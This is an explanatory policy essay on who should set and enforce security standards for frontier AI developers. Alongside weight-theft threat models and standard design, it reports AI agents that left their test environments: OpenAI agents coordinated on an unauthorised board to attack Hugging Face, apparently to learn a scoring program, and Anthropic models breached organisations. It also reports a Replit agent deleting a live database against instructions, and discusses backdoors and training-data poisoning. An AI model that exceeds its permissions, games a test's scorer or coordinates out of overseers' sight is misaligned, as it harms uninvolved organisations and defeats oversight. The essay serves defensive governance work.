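# Who should set and enforce security standards for frontier AI developers: industry or government

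## The question and the four possible arrangements

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence models. They must protect their models against theft, tampering and misuse. They must also keep their AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, inside the systems the agents have permission to enter. A security standard turns these duties into requirements for protecting models, data and systems, precise enough that someone can check whether a developer meets them. For example, a standard might require two named people to approve every copy of a model. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about who should write these requirements and, above all, who should enforce them.

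Developers have their own reasons to protect their models, which are expensive property, and the leading firms have the money and engineers to do so. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, but explain why it may not be enough. When a breach would hurt the public more than the company, the company has too little reason to pay for the protection the public needs. Competition weakens the incentive further, since a firm that slows down to secure its systems may fall behind rivals that do not.

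The question became pressing in 2026 because agents belonging to leading developers broke into other organisations' computers and rival answers followed. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for the industry (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). In November the Australian government announced plans for legislated standards and a regulator to enforce them on every frontier company operating in the country (Boston 25 News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*).

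### Frontier developers and model weights

Mitch and colleagues define a frontier developer as one whose systems match or exceed the most advanced models available at the time and pose elevated risks if someone misuses, steals or compromises them. Under this definition, a company can stop being a frontier developer if its rivals release more advanced models and it does not.

Legislators want a threshold that a company can identify before it starts training, and California based its threshold on computing power. Under the state's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the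 preceding year. A fixed number becomes outdated. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that better data and better algorithms can also produce a leading model, so a threshold based on computing power alone may miss one. California's legislature seems to have expected this, and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The Australian government has so far set no threshold. It refers to the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, which leaves unclear which companies its regulator could cover.

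A frontier developer most needs to protect its model weights, the many numerical parameters that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. RAND (2024) explains that the weights are a thief's most valuable target because they hold the result of all the data, computing power and research that went into the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who copies the weights gets the result without doing the research or paying for the training. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and machines to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief can then run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

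Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have leaked. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted them on several websites.

Model weights run to terabytes, and most people who work with a model never need to read the file, so a company can protect it behind an interface that answers queries without releasing a copy. The architecture is much harder to keep secret, because many engineers have to know it and one of them can take it elsewhere from memory. Securing the weights is pointless once a developer has published them, since anyone can download a copy.

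### Where security meets safety

Debates about AI use "safety" and "security" loosely, and sometimes as synonyms. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent. Safety means avoiding unintended harm from design flaws, misunderstood goals or unfamiliar conditions. Security means resilience against deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. The paper gives the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, will reveal an accidental error, but an eavesdropper who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match. The sender needs cryptography and a secret key to guard against the eavesdropper. Similarly, a self-driving car may drive well and still be easy to hijack, and a medical system may keep its records confidential while giving biased advice.

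Security and safety have always overlapped. When a hijacked car crashes, a security failure becomes a safety failure. If a model follows instructions in any text it reads, an attacker can exploit that flaw by hiding instructions in an email or a web page.

An agent that leaves its test environment and enters a stranger's server is even harder to classify as a safety or security failure. No thief is involved, and perhaps nobody intended any harm, so it is a safety failure under Lin and colleagues' definition. But for the organisation that owns the server, it is an intrusion. The remedies are also largely security measures, such as isolated networks, narrow permissions and logs that someone reads. California's law already lists both the theft of weights and the loss of control over a model as "critical safety incidents" when either leads to death or injury. It therefore seems right to count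 the containment of a developer's own agents as part of security. A security enforcer can leave problems such as a chatbot's poor medical advice to others.

### Four jobs that debate runs together

Regulating AI security involves four jobs. Risk identification means working out who might attack, what they could take, and what an AI agent might do unprompted. Standard-setting means deciding what developers must do about those risks. Verification means checking whether they do it. Enforcement means making them comply, either by imposing sanctions or by withdrawing a benefit.

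An intelligence agency probably knows most about which foreign services are trying to steal a developer's model weights, while the developer's security team knows how many employees can open the file. A committee of engineers from several companies could draw on both to write a rule that nobody may copy the full weights to another machine unless two named people approve, and that the system must record every copy. An audit firm could then read the records, count the copies, and try to make an unapproved one from an ordinary employee's account. If it succeeds, the firm can only report the fact. Somebody else has to impose a consequence, perhaps a regulator that fines the company, a government department that cancels a contract, or an insurer that raises the premium.

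So a single short rule can involve half a dozen parties, or only one if nobody supervises the developer and it does all four jobs itself.

Distinguishing between the jobs makes it easier to find the cause when something goes wrong. If the weights leak even though the company followed the rule, the standard was too weak, or whoever identified the risks had the wrong attacker in mind. If the company ignored the rule and nobody noticed, verification failed. If the violation was known and nobody acted on it, enforcement failed. Changing the enforcer fixes only this last problem.

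Researchers have divided the work in similar ways. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the AI policy writer Brundage divides it into an agreed standard for what is secure enough, incentives for companies to follow it, and evidence to convince outsiders that they do. He wants federal fines for violations, but he also wants insurers, investors and large customers to demand compliance independently. This is partly so that other pressure remains if one source weakens through capture, in which a regulator or standards body comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Anderljung and colleagues list standard-setting, visibility for regulators, and compliance. Mitch and colleagues compared seven US security regimes and found that all of them had four elements, namely leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. Where one element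 was weak, compliance tended to be worse.

None of these lists includes risk identification as a separate item. This is a real omission, because a committee cannot judge a security rule until it has decided which threats the rule should address. Two-person approval, for example, may well stop a careless or dishonest employee, but it does little against a foreign intelligence service that already controls the machine storing the weights.

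Governments do divide the jobs in practice. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the Australian proposal. Companies would identify the risks of their own models and publish frameworks for managing them, independent evaluators would examine the models, and the new regulator would punish non-compliance with technical help from the country's AI Safety Institute.

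### The four arrangements

The four jobs can be assigned in many ways, since each has several candidates, but most proposals fall into one of four groups. The groups differ mainly in who makes the final decision when a developer does not comply.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who verifies | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-enforcement | The developer, for itself | The developer, sometimes with assessors it hires | The developer's own management |
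| Industry body | An organisation that developers run or fund | The body, or auditors it accepts | The body, by suspending a certificate or a membership |
| Government rules | A legislature or public agency | Inspectors, or auditors who report to the agency | The agency or a court, by fines or an order to stop |
| Co-regulation | Firms or their industry body, subject to government approval | Usually the industry body, under government supervision | The industry body first, with a public authority able to overrule it |

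Company self-enforcement needs no new institution. A developer publishes commitments, checks whether it meets them and fixes any failures it finds. The only pressure to be strict comes from customers, investors and concern for its reputation. Under an industry body, competitors also judge the developer. In the payment card industry, for example, the industry's own council issues the security requirements for merchants and payment processors. Such a body can demand more of a firm when the firm would lose more by staying outside it.

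Government rules, such as those for nuclear plants, bind a company whether or not it agrees. A government can also act as a customer and buy only from suppliers that meet its requirements. Mitch and colleagues treat this as a separate option because a developer can avoid the requirements by forgoing federal business. On the question of who decides, it belongs with government rules, because officials still write the requirements and judge who has met them. Under co-regulation, industry does much of the work, but a public authority can approve, correct or overrule it. In the US electricity sector, an association of power companies developed security standards, which the federal government later approved and made mandatory.

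California's law does not fit neatly into any of the four arrangements. It requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework, which must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders, and it sets civil penalties for violations. But the company chooses those security practices itself. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly called the approach "very light-touch" and centred on transparency. The result is self-enforcement with a legal duty to follow the published framework, and it falls short of co-regulation because no official approves the framework's contents.

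Mitch and colleagues rate mandatory government standards best for security but worst for the burden on companies, and self-regulation the reverse. These ratings are judgments informed by the seven cases, 17 interviews and published literature. They concede that public data on how secure the regulated companies actually were did not allow firm conclusions about which approach protects best.

### Two claims

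Two claims recur in the debate. The first is that a credible body should make developers responsible for enforcing security standards. A body is credible if it has enough authority, independence, expertise, access and power to punish that companies expect to have to comply. The second is that the risks and the standards must be identified before anyone chooses the enforcing body.

The claim about responsibility can mean two different things, even though it sounds like common ground. It can mean that developers should police themselves collectively, through a body that answers to them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan such a body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the one that oversees US brokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The claim can also mean that an outside authority should require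 each developer to police itself, and should answer to the public for the result.

The rule on copying weights shows how the two readings differ. On the collective reading, the developers' association reads each member's records and decides what to do about an unapproved copy. On the other reading, each company's security department must catch the engineer who made the copy, and the authority penalises the company if the department fails. If the authority overlooks repeated failures, ministers or legislators can hold it to account. An executive who wants no regulator and an official who wants a strong one could therefore sign the same sentence because each thinks it refers to a different body.

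The claim about sequence has respectable support. Mitch and colleagues advise decision-makers to pick an approach based on the purpose of the regime, the level of risk they perceive and how far they trust market incentives. Anderljung and colleagues, writing in 2023 when models were far weaker, warned that premature government action could lock in poor rules, and urged early investment in standards and ways to test against them. They declined to say which agency should enforce the rules, though they called that "a very important question". But they also thought governments could consider requiring developers to report on their work well before the standards were complete. And even if the choice of an enforcer can wait, somebody still has to choose who identifies the risks and writes the standards.

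## Identifying the risks and writing standards that can be checked

The most detailed public work on threats to frontier AI, by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, covers only model weights. They interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They then scored how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Eight methods were probably out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company that has only defended itself against criminals may have no protection against those eight.

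Strong defenses against one method of theft do not make up for weak defenses against another. A thief who cannot break a file's encryption may find a less protected copy or pay an employee who can open it.

### What a developer can lose, and to whom

Research secrets, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make models better, are worth stealing as well as weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 ways to steal them. A rival who learns them can close a technical lead without stealing any weights, and some secrets could make dangerous capabilities easier to build. Weights sit in one very large file, whereas research secrets are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some can be leaked in a short conversation or learned from a glance at a screen. Limiting how much data may leave the building would do almost nothing to protect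 them, since the key idea might fit in a paragraph, so protection has to start with who knows which secrets.

Sabotage leaves the developer with a model it can no longer trust. An attacker might plant a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, or give the model a secret loyalty to someone other than its owner. *AI Integrity*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that this risk gets too little attention. Customers notice when a service is down, so developers already have a commercial reason to keep it running, and model theft has been written about elsewhere. A well-made backdoor, however, shows no signs until someone uses it. The paper gives the example of a security researcher who, working alone in 2025, placed text in public code repositories used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and so created a way around the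 model's safety restrictions.

Ordinary software security only partly protects against sabotage. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 classes of weakness in generative AI systems. Most differ fundamentally from software flaws because they often come from the training data or from the way a model learns. Engineers can't fix weaknesses of that kind by finding and replacing a faulty line of code.

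Insiders can cause any of these losses. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A foreign state can recruit an employee through bribery or extortion, or get its own candidate hired. Governments handle this danger with security clearances, which private companies cannot issue. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for stopping the most capable states, proposes a private, five-tier vetting system but leaves open whether any private system can be good enough.

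The remaining risk comes from the developer's own agents, which can do damage even when their access is legitimate. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, by the America First Policy Institute, a US advocacy group, describes how an agent belonging to the startup Replit deleted a company's live database in July 2025, despite explicit instructions not to. In 2026, agents from leading developers entered systems they had no permission to access.

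### What the 2026 incidents added

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). OpenAI had been running the agents through a cybersecurity test, supposedly in isolation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

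On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar breaches: three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had configured wrongly, some as far back as April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Australia's plan for a regulator followed a breach by OpenAI involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

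RAND's 2024 list covers the theft of model weights by outsiders or by insiders with a motive, so it does not cover events like these. In the 2026 cases, the developer's own system was the intruder, and the victims had nothing to do with the test. Measures against theft may therefore fail to prevent such intrusions. If a company let only 1 gigabyte a day leave its secure machines, stealing a huge file would take much longer, but an agent could still send ten million 100-byte commands a day. A rule for agents has to restrict which systems they can reach and what they can do there.

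OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim had gone public. A standard could also set a maximum time between an agent's first unauthorised connection and the developer's alarm. An assessor could check this by releasing a harmless test agent and measuring how long the alarm takes. Testing agents only one at a time would be a mistake, because an agent on its own cannot coordinate with others as these agents did through the shared board.

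Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving model as a kind of insider and expect defences against states to largely work against it too. They are partly right. Their design cuts the development network off from the internet, so a test agent inside it could not reach an outside server unless the isolation failed. But a customer's agent has to use outside systems to be useful, so products cannot generally be isolated this way. The draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, though its authors expect later versions to address it more directly.

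### RAND's five security levels

Once a developer knows what it is protecting, it has to decide which attacker to plan for. Each of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, consists of a type of attacker and the minimum measures that experts thought would stop that attacker from stealing the weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular software updates |
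| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through restricted software, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Limits on output built into hardware, regular attempts to steal the company's own weights, four independent layers |
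| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the controls of the levels below it. A company gets much of SL1 by using modern cloud services and configuring them sensibly. SL2 mainly requires applying well-known security measures to every system, since one forgotten server can expose the rest. It offers no defence against insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at this level.

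At SL3, the security team has to start assuming that an attacker already has some unexpected access, perhaps as an employee. It therefore reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights, and makes sure that no single failure exposes them.

At SL4, hardware instead of software has to enforce the limits at the most critical points, because a state may know of software flaws that the software's makers have not discovered. The security team needs experience with intelligence agencies and the authority to refuse colleagues' requests for exceptions. Experts argued most about these controls because they make research slower and less convenient.

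SL5 assumes a much stronger attacker than the lower levels do. Thiergart and colleagues describe this attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, spending years and up to $1 billion on the operation. RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most such operations. In 2024 it judged the level unattainable and said that companies would probably need help from the national security community. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) takes the same view, partly because each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last.

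It is hard to know which level developers have reached. Thiergart gave an estimate in an undated talk, *Security*, and warned that nobody states this publicly. She thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might be starting on parts of SL4. This is one expert's impression, though a well-placed one, since her task force works with security engineers from the leading companies. Anthropic's own account, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), is compatible with it. The company said it had introduced new controls against theft, including early limits on outgoing data, but it did not claim to stop a state programme that singled it out. (Anthropic's "safety levels" are its own scale and do not correspond number for number to RAND's.)

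If Thiergart is right, existing protection is about two levels short of what is needed against the attacker that worries governments. Experts agree least about those two levels. RAND found broad agreement about SL1 and SL2, but on the top levels, some experts thought the SL3 controls would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An inspector could therefore apply SL2 today without much argument, but a fine for missing an SL4 control would invite a dispute about whether the control was needed.

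RAND expects security teams to adapt the controls it lists for each security level, and says the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. As a result, a company that claims to be at SL3 may mean that it has installed the listed controls, that it has installed others it considers equivalent, or that it believes it could withstand an attack by a criminal syndicate. A standard has to specify which of these it requires.

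### Three ways to write a standard

Mitch and colleagues found three basic types of requirement in the US regimes they studied. A prescriptive standard specifies the measure, for example which encryption to use and how to apply it. An outcome-based standard specifies the result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A risk-informed standard requires more of companies that face greater threats.

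Prescriptive rules suit firms that do similar things with similar equipment. The payment card industry can specify network controls in detail because shops and payment processors all handle the same kind of data. Such rules are easy to understand, and one security manager told Mitch and colleagues that this made the detailed rules for classified information easier to follow. Prescriptive rules fail when the required measure does not suit the site. A university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building gains little from a rule requiring a fence around the whole site, and would do better to control the doors of that building. A company can also complete the checklist and assume it is secure when it is not.

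Outcome-based rules avoid requiring measures that don't suit a site, such as a fence in the wrong place. The US programme for high-risk chemical facilities had 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and each site wrote a plan for meeting them. An assessor must then review each plan individually and judge whether it is good enough, which takes time and expertise. Two competent assessors may disagree, and a company that wants to save money can argue that a cheaper measure will do. Guidance can also go out of date under outcome-based rules. A government audit found that the chemical programme had not revised its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade.

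A risk-informed rule focuses effort where the danger is greatest, but it depends on an honest and competent risk assessment. Small medical practices struggled to complete the assessments required by US health privacy rules because they lacked the expertise. Frontier developers have plenty of expertise, but they have an incentive to understate the risk, because a company that rates its own model as dangerous must then pay for stronger protection.

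Many regimes mix the types. The chemical programme used a risk-informed threshold, applying only to sites that held certain quantities of dangerous substances, and then set outcomes for those sites. The card industry's standard is prescriptive, but it lets a firm use a different measure if the firm can show that the measure achieves the same objective.

### One goal in three forms

The differences are easier to see when the goal stays the same. Suppose a developer must stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, which take up 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes). The figures in the following rules are illustrative.

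#### A prescriptive rule

"No more than 1 gigabyte a day may leave the machines that hold the weights, and hardware must enforce this limit." The shortest possible time for a theft over the network is the size of the weights divided by the daily limit:

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per day = 2,000 days

That is about five and a half years, by which time the model will probably be obsolete. The limit's main advantage is that it works even if nobody notices the thief. An inspector can also check it in a day by trying to send 2 gigabytes of meaningless data and confirming that the second gigabyte does not get through.

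The calculation depends on its assumptions. If the thief can compress the weights to a quarter of their size without ruining the model, the theft takes 500 days. If the company has to raise the limit to 100 gigabytes a day to serve its customers, a thief could take the full file in 20 days. One gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens, at about four bytes per token, which is ample for a research team but may be far too little for a popular chatbot. The experts RAND consulted had a heated debate about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

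The limit does not stop a thief who walks out with a disk. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft relies on such a cap, propose that companies move larger amounts of data between secure sites on encrypted disks. This keeps the cap intact, but someone then has to guard the disks, because a company could pass the inspector's test every day and still have its weights stolen in transit.

#### An outcome-based rule

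A standard that can be checked could read: "An independent team of 20 specialists, with $10 million and 12 months, must fail to remove more than 1 per cent of a decoy file the same size as the weights." The team receives the design documents and an ordinary employee's account at the start, since a state could probably obtain both. It may attack through the network, the building and the staff, within the law. Its target is a decoy with the same protection as the weights, so that the test doesn't put the real model at risk. The developer can defend itself however it likes.

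This rule covers the van. It also covers the forgotten copy and the employee who holds the door open, and whoever wrote the prescriptive rule did not have to think of these in advance. The budget and the time limit are essential because without them a developer could hire two consultants for two weeks and report that they found nothing.

But the test team is much weaker than a state. It has 2 per cent of the people and 1 per cent of the money that Thiergart and colleagues attribute to an SL5 attacker, and it cannot threaten anyone's family. If the team breaks in, that proves the developer is vulnerable, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the developer is secure. Even if ten independent teams of equal skill all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent per attempt, at 95 per cent confidence, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about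 one time in 20. A state can try more than once, and ten such tests would cost $100 million.

Regulators can still base standards on outcomes without running a test of this size. For example, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to specify which attackers their security is meant to stop. An enforcer then has to decide what evidence it will accept that the security would stop them.

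#### A risk-informed rule

"Before training a model, and every six months afterwards, the developer must assess how much a state would gain by stealing it. If the model can carry out a substantial part of AI research without human help, the developer must apply the 1-gigabyte limit and pass the annual attack test. For less capable models, SL3 controls are enough." Automated research is a sensible trigger for the stricter controls, since Thiergart and colleagues name a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary case for SL5. For models that the US government buys, Mitch and colleagues instead sketch tiers based on the sensitivity of the data, with SL5 protection for models that handle secret intelligence or inform military decisions.

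The rule spares a company from heavily securing a model nobody wants to steal. It fails if the company underestimates the model, either by mistake or to avoid the expense of protecting it. It can also fail when everyone is honest, because secure buildings and specially designed chips take years to plan. If the duty to protect a model begins only when it crosses the threshold, the model may spend those years in a building that cannot protect it. Thiergart's task force therefore wants companies to prepare early enough to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and then to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

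A workable standard for this goal would probably use all three forms. It would set the threshold by forecast capability so that construction starts in time, require the output limit as a minimum, and use the attack test to find what the limit misses. The prescriptive part is the easiest to enforce. A regulator can fine a company for a missing device after a single visit, whereas a company fined for failing an attack test would dispute whether the attackers were realistic.

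### The standards that already exist

Whoever writes the standards can build on existing documents. Mitch and colleagues note that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on several, including NIST SP 800-53, SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and RAND's security levels. These documents serve different purposes, and a company can satisfy one while falling far short of another.

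NIST, the US standards agency, publishes and updates SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls for information systems. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*, from the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, refers to release 5.2.0 and a catalogue last modified on 11 May 2026. Many entries contain blanks to fill in. The control on data theft, for instance, requires an organisation to prevent information from leaving and to test this at a frequency the organisation chooses. An assessor can check compliance with the testing requirement only after that frequency has been filled in. FedRAMP fills in some of the blanks for cloud providers, and an AI standard could do the same for developers.

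A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's assessment of whether a company's controls are suitable under general criteria for security and related matters. The company describes its own controls, so two SOC 2 reports may cover very different levels of protection. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security. A company must assess its risks, choose controls, assign responsibility and keep improving, and an outside certifier can confirm that it does. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) applies a similar approach to the management of AI. All three can show that a company is organised, but none limits how fast model weights can leave the company's systems or specifies how large an attack it should withstand.

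NIST has also begun to adapt its catalogue to AI. In August 2025 it proposed overlays, which select and adjust existing controls for a particular use. The proposal covered both AI developers and users of AI agents. An overlay saves work for organisations that already follow SP 800-53, because it lists only what differs. The Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, has published guidance on basic security practices for its members. This guidance can spread good habits, but developers are not required to follow it.

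The most specific document is the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, published as version 0.1 in March 2026. It is an overlay on SP 800-53. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wrote it with a technical group of about 100 people, including government security specialists and engineers from frontier developers. The acknowledgements list the security chiefs of OpenAI and other companies, although the draft says this does not imply endorsement of everything in it. It is deliberately incomplete, covering only measures that a developer must plan years ahead.

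The core of the draft is the "weight enclave", a group of machines in a single building. Only these enclaves may hold the protected weights, and only tested and signed programs may run in them. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and at least two people must approve sensitive operations. The machines are part of a larger network with no outside connection, in rooms built to rules the US government uses for its most sensitive intelligence. Researchers can still try out unreviewed code, but only in confined environments outside the enclaves.

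### Which gaps remain

In 2025, Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 with SP 800-53, the payment card standard, two sets of US government guidance and a companion to ISO/IEC 27001. They found no detailed standard for several important measures. Many of these belonged to young fields, where engineers had not yet agreed on good practice. The SL5 draft has since addressed some of these measures, to varying degrees.

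| Measure without a detailed standard in 2025 | What the SL5 draft provides | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | A hardware limit around every weight enclave | The size of the limit, which each company sets for itself |
| Attempts to steal the company's own weights | A duty to run such tests, taken from SP 800-53 | How often, by whom and with what budget |
| Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it | Requirements for memory isolation, encryption and resistance to tampering | Chips that meet them all |
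| Detection of malicious inputs | Quarantine and screening of all data from outside | A detection method that works against skilled attackers |

Closing the first two gaps requires choosing a number, since engineers already know how to limit a connection and how to hire an attack team. The draft omits the limit because the right one depends on the size of the model and on how much output the company needs. But as long as each developer sets its own limit, an enforcer can only check whether the developer obeys it. A company that allowed 100 gigabytes a day could comply as fully as one that allowed a single gigabyte. A standards committee could close this gap within months by setting a minimum time that copying out the weights must take, say 1,000 days, and letting each company calculate its limit from that.

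The other two gaps need research or new products. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and that commercial chip makers do not design their chips to resist physical attacks. They also concede that even the best available methods for detecting malicious inputs are inadequate against sophisticated opponents. No developer could comply with a rule that required reliable detection now. For now, a standard can require quarantine, human review of suspicious material and spending on research, all of which an inspector can verify.

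Mitch and colleagues also list organisational measures, such as vetting investors and setting up honeypots (decoy systems that expose intruders). Companies could probably adopt these without years of preparation, so these measures fall outside the draft's main purpose, but they still need detailed standards.

Speed is a problem for all of this work. NIST normally writes standards by publishing drafts, collecting comments and looking for consensus, which takes longer than developers take to release a new model. It has started a pilot project, "Zero Drafts", to produce early versions faster. Mitch and colleagues warn that rushing could make a practice standard before anyone knows whether it is the best one. This is a reason to move quickly on measures engineers understand well, such as output limits, and slowly on detecting malicious data.

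Standards for a developer's own agents are less developed than standards for weights. CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests AI models and writes voluntary guidance, recognises that agents raise their own security problems and, according to the America First Policy Institute, has said that these concerns are holding back the use of agents in federal agencies. In 2026 the government was still asking companies and researchers for information about these problems. Yet some of the rules needed in light of the July incidents would require no new science. A developer can keep a list of the systems its agents may contact, block access to all others, and have an outsider confirm before each test that the block works.

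Even a precise requirement leaves open who confirms that a company meets it. For secure buildings, the SL5 draft gives this job to the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager.

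## Whether the standards must come before the enforcing body

Thiergart and colleagues named a verifier while they were still writing the standard. People who want the standards settled before anyone picks an enforcing body assume that the choice of body can wait. Their argument is good where the design of the enforcer depends on what it has to enforce.

### How a risk could determine the enforcer

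The argument for setting standards first is that the risk determines what protection a developer needs, and the protection determines what an enforcer must know, see and be able to compel. A government that picks the enforcer before working this out may therefore end up with one that has the wrong staff or too little power.

Suppose the main danger is a foreign intelligence service stealing model weights. The developer then needs isolated networks and secure buildings. The enforcer needs inspectors who can enter those buildings, testers who can imitate a state's attacks, and information about what foreign services are attempting. Some of this information is classified, so the enforcer's staff need government security clearances.

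Now suppose the main danger is a developer's own agents breaking into a hospital's computers. The enforcer would need prompt incident reports, access to the agents' logs, and investigators who can reconstruct what the agents did. Security clearances would help little. If a legislature set up this second body and then decided that theft was the greater danger, the body would have capable investigators but no right to inspect a data centre.

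Mitch and colleagues design their model regimes along these lines. The regime meant to withstand foreign states includes in-person inspections and attack tests by the government, while the industry-led one relies on outside auditors and regular scans for known weaknesses. They think a government-led regime may be warranted if decision-makers believe frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and that a more measured view of the risk may justify a lighter one. Decision-makers would therefore judge the risk before choosing a regime, but they would not need a finished standard. In the government-led model, a new institute in the Commerce Department would take charge, and its requirements would draw on NIST standards "if developed".

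Others have come closer to the standards-first view. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, describes a debate over whether Britain should create a frontier AI regulator soon or leave it to a later bill. The reason for delay, according to the paper, is that "AI safety standards and scientific understanding of risks are still nascent". When critics in the United States complained that the White House would not publish its framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of new models, a columnist replied in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that "there isn't a ball to hide yet", meaning that nobody has a mature test to keep secret.

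Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, apply similar reasoning to automated AI research. They would first specify the thresholds at which it becomes severely dangerous, and push companies to change course only if a threshold is crossed. They also warn against creating a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. They still recommend building up the government's expertise now, because their strategy would be impossible to carry out without preparation.

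In the best-known academic proposal, published in 2023, Anderljung and colleagues put standard-setting first among three building blocks for regulation, but they did not say it had to be complete before the other two began. In their view, the models then in use did not yet appear capable of severe harm to public safety. A government that accepted this in 2023 could reasonably spend a few years on standards. That delay is harder to justify after the break-ins of 2026.

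### Britain starts with best practice

Britain offers an example of the standards-first approach. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, usually before their release. On 12 October 2026, AISI announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it would work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It explained that AI capabilities had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that some risks now appear during a model's development. It added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

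Best practices are attractive when the problem is this new, because engineers can drop a measure that breaks something without asking a legislature to change the law. One example is the set of guidelines OpenAI published on 29 September for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include storing records of what agents do where nobody can alter them, repeatedly attacking the test environment to find its gaps, and automatically pausing a training run when a monitor detects dangerous behaviour.

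In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents during training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, developers should shut down undesired behaviour, confirm that their agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notify the government. An inspector could already check most of this, including whether a developer kept unalterable records and whether it confirmed containment before restarting its agents.

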